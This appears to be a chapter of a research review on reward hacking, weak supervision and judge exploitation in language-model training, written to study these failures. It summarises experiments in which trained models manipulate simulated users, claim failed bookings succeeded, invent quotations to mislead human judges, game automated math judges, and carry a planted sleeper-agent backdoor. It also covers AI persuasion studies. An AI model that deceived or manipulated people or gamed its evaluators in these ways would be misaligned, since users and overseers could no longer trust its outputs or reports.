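Some experiments have measured whether models copy the errors in their labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of a human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a stronger model on those imperfect labels. They compared this student with the same strong model trained on correct labels, using a measure called the performance gap recovered:

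(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that matched its supervisor's accuracy would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. But it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

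Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, kept the labels correct but used only easy questions for training. Their measure was the share of the benefit of training on hard questions that easy ones could provide:

(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

with every score taken on hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%.

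These models are now old, but the results are evidence that a system can be more accurate than its labels. A model that has already learned a lot from text may need labels mainly to show it which task to do. Gradient descent may then often favour the intended rule even when the labels don't require it.

The results are also compatible with Theorem 5.1. If a student can't predict its supervisor's mistakes, those mistakes act like noise, and the best strategy is to give the right answer. A small model's errors are probably harder to predict than people's, because human misconceptions appear throughout the text that language models learn from. Burns and colleagues themselves warned that future models may be very good at imitating human errors.

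The easy-to-hard tests can't distinguish an honest system from one that reports what a well-informed person would believe, because experts knew the answers to the hard questions and both systems would have scored well. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that the judges would reliably get wrong and that the system has the information to get right.

Later work has found limits even without this complication. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the basic method fails when the data shifts, often leaving the strong model less accurate than its weak supervisors. They recovered much of the loss by learning how much to rely on each of several supervisors. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed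 on them, and found that training on easy questions didn't bring consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed as future work experiments on whether honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

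## Experiments in which an automated judge stands in for people

Researchers need to track both the judge's approval and the true objective throughout training to see whether a policy is improving or only learning what its judge will accept. This takes more human verdicts than most projects can pay for, and for many tasks nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore often replace the people with a language model or a fixed rule.

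Some of these experiments define the automated judge's verdict as the truth. They can measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates, but they can't detect the judge's own errors. Others use a task with an answer key, such as school mathematics, and hide the key from the judge. These also show how often the judge accepts wrong answers, and how that rate changes as a policy trains against the judge.

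An automated judge lets researchers repeat a run many times while changing one thing, and study harmful behaviour without exposing anyone to it. But its error rates don't carry over to people. A language model may accept a stock phrase that would convince no person, or catch an arithmetic slip that a tired person would miss. A frozen model also judges its ten-thousandth answer as it would have judged its first, whereas a person might notice a pattern and become suspicious. Wen and colleagues also trained on an automated reward, but they tested the resulting models on people.

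### Overoptimization curves

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but hadn't measured it carefully, because human labels cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

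Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n selection, and recorded the gold score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, but from 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. The gold model was imperfect too, since it gave an answer about a pothole 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

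Proxies of any size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The researchers measured that movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence used in the drift penalty. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that later scores closely followed these curves:

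best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ by method and reward model. The true score peaks where the curve's slope is zero, which gives the following results.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope is zero when | α − 2βd = 0 | α − β log d − β = 0 |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α² / (4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
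| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 for best-of-n. The score then peaks at 0.6 when d is 2. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, this means choosing from about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers the score would fall to 0.40, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. In best-of-n, d grows slowly as the number of answers rises, but in reinforcement learning it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because each step starts from the last one. If the fitted curve still holds that far out, a run that continues for 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak will lose everything it gained.

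The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. A smaller β moves the peak further out and, if α is larger than β, makes it higher, but does not remove it. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one. Its score peaked at almost the same distance, which is mildly reassuring, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

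The drift penalty was no better than stopping training early, because policies that had moved equally far got the same gold score with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the true score on average. The true score rises by

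variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

for each point of proxy score. If the noise has half the variance of the true score, each extra point on the proxy brings two-thirds of a real one. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, the problem that the theory of coverage describes.

They also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and the same constants throughout, the final score rises by βd log k. The formula implies that both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs are multiplied by k. That can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang,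 Tian and colleagues (2026), cites later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimization but brought smaller gains each time.

Researchers still use this design. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula adds the amount of preference data as a variable and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

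All these curves describe errors in the reward model, not in the judge. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of what their setup can't capture.

### Simulated users

Chatbot users also judge the chatbot, for example by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers don't have to pay for this feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training on it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

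In one setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, users approved when the chatbot agreed with their political views. In a third, users were undecided about a risky action. If they took it, they had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. In the last, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool failed without their seeing it, and they tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot told them.

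Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans, endorse extreme political views and leave out the drawbacks of risky actions. When a booking failed, it claimed it had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message, with the user in the place of the judge who sees only the log.

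These results depend partly on how Williams and colleagues designed the users, and they accept that such feedback isn't typical. In the therapy setting, they therefore made only some users manipulable, using background text that described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the background text didn't describe these users as gullible.

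This fits Friedl and colleagues' account of learnable mistakes, since a weakness in a few judges affects training only if the model can identify the judge. Paid judges are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about which of them will judge its answer.

Standard tests would probably not have caught the change. Even when every user was manipulable, training often had no effect on scores for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% were manipulable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

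The researchers tried to reduce the harm by mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to help but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a second judge and remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which was harder to detect.

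The experiment had no real users, and recruiting them for conversations about drug use and theft would have raised ethical problems. GPT-4o-mini also scored most of the outcomes, so the measured harm depends partly on an automated judge. The experiment can't show how many people would reward such behaviour, but the 2% result suggests that a model could learn it even if few people did. Training on the same feedback also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

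### Error rates before and after training

The studies of human judges measured how often people accept wrong outputs, but not how that rate changes when a system trains on their approval. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured that change for automated judges. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was right.

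For each pairing of judge and policy, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. He then tracked the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at that threshold. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of unseen problems before training. The judges come from three families of openly available models.

| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
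|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 27% | 89% | 21% |

With the larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge came to accept 54% of wrong answers, and the other judges came to accept between 78% and 99%. The wrong answers they accepted were typically fluent solutions containing a mistake. One had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

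No pairing raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The judges' rewards might have been at fault, or the training might have been too short for any reward to help, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance (−1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But its accuracy was about the same at the end of the answer-key runs as at the start, so the weak judges' rewards probably did cause its accuracy to fall as low as 2% in the earlier runs.

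Accuracy on the training problems was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, and for the smaller policy it went from about 22% to as much as 47%. During training, a policy chooses its words partly at random. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from these random attempts converging on the answer the policy would already have given without the randomness.

The experiment also tested whether the speed at which a policy learns to fool its judge depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had pointed to the gap in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In Wang's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger policy. If the gap were decisive, the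 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its policy needed only about 26 steps to get the judge to accept half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, while the policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge needed about 90.

How badly a judge was eventually fooled also correlated more strongly with its initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than with the gap (rank correlations of −0.69 and −0.30). But with only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when a policy is more capable than its judge.

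The models were also very small by current standards, the judges answered yes or no without any reasoning, and each pairing had two to four runs. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

### Large gains followed by collapse

Training on a judge's approval can also improve a policy greatly before that approval fails as a reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same word problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the model evaluated its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy from training on the answer key.

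The researchers then continued training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, and many repeated the final answer over and over or contained claims that it was the only logical conclusion.

Wang's policies showed no comparable early gain, probably because they had less room to improve. He had already trained them on 2,000 worked solutions, and even training with the answer key then added only a few points. Rentschler and Roberts started with a model without this preparation, and training with the answer key also took it above 90%. Training on the evaluator's approval was apparently enough to bring out an ability the model nearly had, but not to stop the model from exploiting the evaluator afterwards.

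Using several evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Averaging the verdicts of four models, including the policy itself, made the reward smoother, but the policy still found bad solutions that most of the models endorsed.

Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it heavily penalizes a confident "no". In an invented example, an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.88 to 0.96 when the evaluator isn't shown the correct answer, which increases the reward by 0.087. If the evaluator is shown the correct answer on 1% of problems and gives a wrong solution there a probability of 0.0001, the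 average penalty is about 0.092, which is enough to cancel the gain.

This remedy needs correct answers to problems like the rest, so it may not work where nobody can solve the hardest ones.

### Decisive arguments without better judgment

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. No answer key exists for such dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about each one, then compared them in pairs for quality, and its preferences became the reward. The researchers hoped that a model trained to argue well would also judge well.

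The model seemed a reasonable judge of arguments. It was shown pairs of human-written arguments in both orders, and when it picked the same argument each time, its choice matched that of human raters in 78.5% of cases. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model did only slightly better, at 80.4%. The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral questions.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
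|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at understanding fables. It also used words such as "must" and "should" more often, which the reward favoured. A developer who took consistent verdicts as a sign of good moral judgment would have thought the training had succeeded.

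The results for swapped options, storytellers and fables don't depend on an automated judge. The trained model scored the other two behaviours itself, but the 31-billion-parameter model confirmed the direction of both changes. The researchers ran each version of the training only once. Every version used the policy as its own judge, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger, independent judge would have led to better moral judgment.

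### Whether stronger judges prevent the failure

A stronger judge usually delayed or limited the damage in these experiments, but it didn't make continued training safe. With larger proxies, the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves was higher and came after more optimization. In Wang's runs, accuracy held steady under the strongest judge and fell under most of the others, but even the strongest judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

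That acceptance rate had levelled off, which could mean that the judge would keep rejecting the rest. But the runs lasted just 150 to 250 steps, and Rentschler and Roberts saw their collapse only after training much longer than necessary. Wang also cites Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, who found that policies can still exploit more accurate mathematics checkers, especially those given extra training for the job.

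A judge's size did not reliably predict its strength, since Wang's three judges, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accepted very different shares of wrong answers. Adding judges didn't solve the problem either. Rentschler and Roberts' policy fooled a panel of four, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a form of manipulation that the second judge let through. The most successful remedy was to give the evaluator a few correct answers, which supplied information it had lacked without making it more capable.

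A more decisive test would be to train the same policy against a series of increasingly capable judges, and to continue for many times longer than the weakest judge remained reliable. None of these experiments did this with judges that could be wrong.

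## Experiments in which people judged the trained models

Experiments with automated judges can't show whether training also misleads people. A direct test needs human judges, an answer key, and outputs from the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran such a test on reading questions and programming problems. After the models were trained, the judges approved more of their outputs, including far more wrong ones, although the models had barely improved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reported that the reading model had trained on stories cut too short to contain the answers to most of the questions, which changes what the result shows about ordinary RLHF.

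### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. A judge with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. A judge had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

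Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate worked examples: 531 answers with arguments for the reading model and 2,148 programs for the programming model. They then trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debate. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. The researchers trained the programming model with the rule that imitated the judges, which gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests.

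For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After ten practice questions, they dropped those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with the model blindly, and kept 35. They hired 20 students to judge programs and kept 10, after removing some who appeared to have used ChatGPT and others who wrote invalid tests. This screening probably made the remaining judges harder to fool than unscreened paid workers. Judges never saw the same question twice and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

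Each judge gave a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Judges on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise.

| Verdict on a program | Pay |
|---|---|
| Correct, fully confident | $9 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, fully confident | $1 |

This scheme rewards overconfidence. A judge who thinks a program has a 50% chance of working can expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage judges from staying undecided, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as real probabilities.

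### Approval, errors and false positives

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed. The judges also made more mistakes.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
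| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues give their main results as increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS in how often judges accepted wrong outputs. These are percentage points, and the QuALITY figure comes from the task-specific reward model. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise a better model would be wrong only on harder questions. Each question in the reading task has two options, so a model that is wrong both times has chosen the same wrong option. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% must therefore come from the model's arguments, not from its choice of answer.

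The judges' error rate was around 42% before training, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. After training it was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

The figures also show which kind of mistake became more common, because approval minus correctness equals wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, almost all the extra errors on programs would have been wrong acceptances. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, judges would have wrongly accepted about 11 more outputs in 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more, so the trained model's arguments apparently made right answers harder to recognise too.

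The study was small, with about 100 questions behind each false positive rate, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points (assuming one verdict per output). Still, error rates rose for most judges: 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs. Statistical tests comparing each judge's two error rates gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

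The judges did not put less effort into evaluating the trained models. Judges on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Judges on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied content.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. These models improved, and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the original rise. However, approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. On reading questions, the training did not reward good explanations, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and judges often chose "unsure". A developer who compared the models by approval alone would therefore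 probably have preferred the ones trained on the flawed reward to the ones trained on correctness.

### How wrong outputs got past the judges

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence sometimes made no sense or supported the other answer, but afterward it was more convincing. One question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended a wrong answer with an invented quotation full of figures about the economic benefits of open access. The judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

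The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and judges noticed. After training, it tended to defend one option throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler.

Programs fooled people in a different way, by passing the tests that judges wrote. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one pair, the judge was fooled by the trained model's program, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The earlier model's program had a separate function for the main check, where the judge could find the mistake. The trained model's program used nested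 loops and conditions with no separate functions, so the judge had to rely on tests, and the program passed all the tests the judge wrote.

Training did not use the judges' tests, but those tests were simple, like the ones that determined the training reward. A program that handled easy inputs and failed on hard ones therefore did well on both. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled on average, with fewer separate functions and more branching, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reward did not measure readability, so the tangled code may have been a side effect of patching programs until they passed easy tests, rather than something training favoured because it confused people.

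### A probe that worked only on planted flaws

Even when people can't see that an output is wrong, the model's internal activity might reveal it. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this idea on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's activity as it processed "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a detector, called a probe. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe scored the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time.

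Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on their own programming model. They replaced the simple difference with a small trained network, tried many settings, and reported the best result. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

A likely reason is that the sleeper agent had learned two ways of behaving and had to register which one applied. The programming model may not have worked out that its program was wrong, in which case there was no hidden knowledge to find. Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory, between an answer that is false and one that the system itself considers false. The test shows that a high score on deliberately planted flaws is weak evidence that a detector will catch flaws that arise in training. It covers only one type of probe and one small model, so it doesn't show that probes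 can't work.

### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this work. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had co-written the study of simulated chatbot users who rewarded harmful advice. When they ran Wen and colleagues' code for the general reward model, they reproduced the automated part of the result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

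Looking for the cause, the researchers found that the training code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. For most questions, the model could only guess an answer and then argue for it.

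The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was accurate. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs and leaves out the story. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission, and few readers would have noticed it.

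The problem was milder in the programming task. The code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which would be harder to read. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

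Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with three changes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story text again.

| Training run | Story text | Accuracy before and after |
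|---|---|---|
| Original study | Shortened for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| New model and prompts | Full story for both | 49% → 72% |
| New model and prompts | Shortened for the policy, none for the reward model | Little better than guessing after training |

They give the improvement with full stories as 49% to 72% in one place and 36% to 70% in another, without explaining the difference. A score of 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing on two-option questions. Perhaps they counted unfinished responses as wrong, since they report that the model sometimes ran out of space before answering.

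The improvement with full stories is large by either figure. Being right is a good way to earn reward when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can check the argument against the text. If neither has the text, training can only improve how the argument sounds.

Reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as a rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared in the third run even though the text was still missing. The older model or the original prompts must therefore also have contributed to it, although their summary attributes it entirely to the missing text. They acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of the model and the prompts. Their definition is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' main claim, which was that approval rose without better answers. A model that learned only to argue better would fit that claim even if its accuracy never fell.

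### The reply from the original researchers

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version that real judges with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that can't see the article is a fair imitation of weak human supervision. Other research on supervising AI systems also uses judges who can't see the full text. They added that several popular training tools shorten inputs too, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may face the same limits. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

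Their own data partly support the first point. Even with the passage available, judges with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time before training. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model didn't have access to the whole story either. But Chandna and colleagues point out that those people had other help, such as opposing arguments or a tool that checked whether quotations were real. A hurried judge with the passage can also look up one suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

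The reply is less convincing about the policy. A judge's lack of time doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the system that has to answer. A developer who wanted correct answers would try not to shorten inputs so much that most questions became unanswerable, even if shortened inputs are common.

Wen and colleagues also described the study as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They said they had designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception of human judges. But the original paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that set out to produce misleading models. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post objected that researchers had cited the study in later papers as a natural example, and would have read it differently had they known how the training worked.

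### Which claims survive

The measurements of people still stand, because Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and criticize how the models were trained, not how the judges were tested. The judges accepted fewer than half of the model's wrong answers to reading questions before it was trained, and about two-thirds afterwards. They had the passage in front of them, but the reward model was never given it. Training on a reward that couldn't detect false arguments therefore produced arguments that also fooled people who had a chance to check. Lang and colleagues describe this study as the work most closely related to their theory of judges who see only part of what happened.

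The programming result is better supported than the reading result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running each program on real tests. Those tests were too easy, but so were the judges' own tests.

The claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues repaired, training made the model considerably more accurate. They didn't repeat the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programming reward. The experiment with the task-specific reward model was missing the same text, so its result is also doubtful.

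A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become more convincing. Suppose that with full stories, people would accept wrong answers as often as they did in the original study, 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% afterwards. If accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted falls from about 24% to about 20%. People would be fooled less often overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Only a human study of the repaired model could show whether that happens.

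The repaired run may also have been too short to reveal a later failure. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment with an automated judge, accuracy rose above 90% before prolonged training made it collapse. Chandna and colleagues saw no collapse in 536 training steps, but they didn't set out to train the model to that point.

### Persuading people in conversation

The models in this dispute are small and old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how well much stronger systems can change people's minds. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

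In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their attitude on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI system. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes.

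In the first two experiments, AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group, and the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. Some debaters then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at key moments, and this reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI systems did.

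Speed and length explain much of the advantage. The AI systems normally replied in under a second with messages of about 294 words. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds, their effect fell by 4.2 points and they only matched the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the limit but not the number of claims. The limit also changed how long people waited and how much they read, so fewer claims may not explain the whole drop.

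The participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues classified the claims with an automated fact-checker, so some classifications may be wrong.

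The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. But a label records what a judge thinks at the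 time, so a later change of mind matters little for training.

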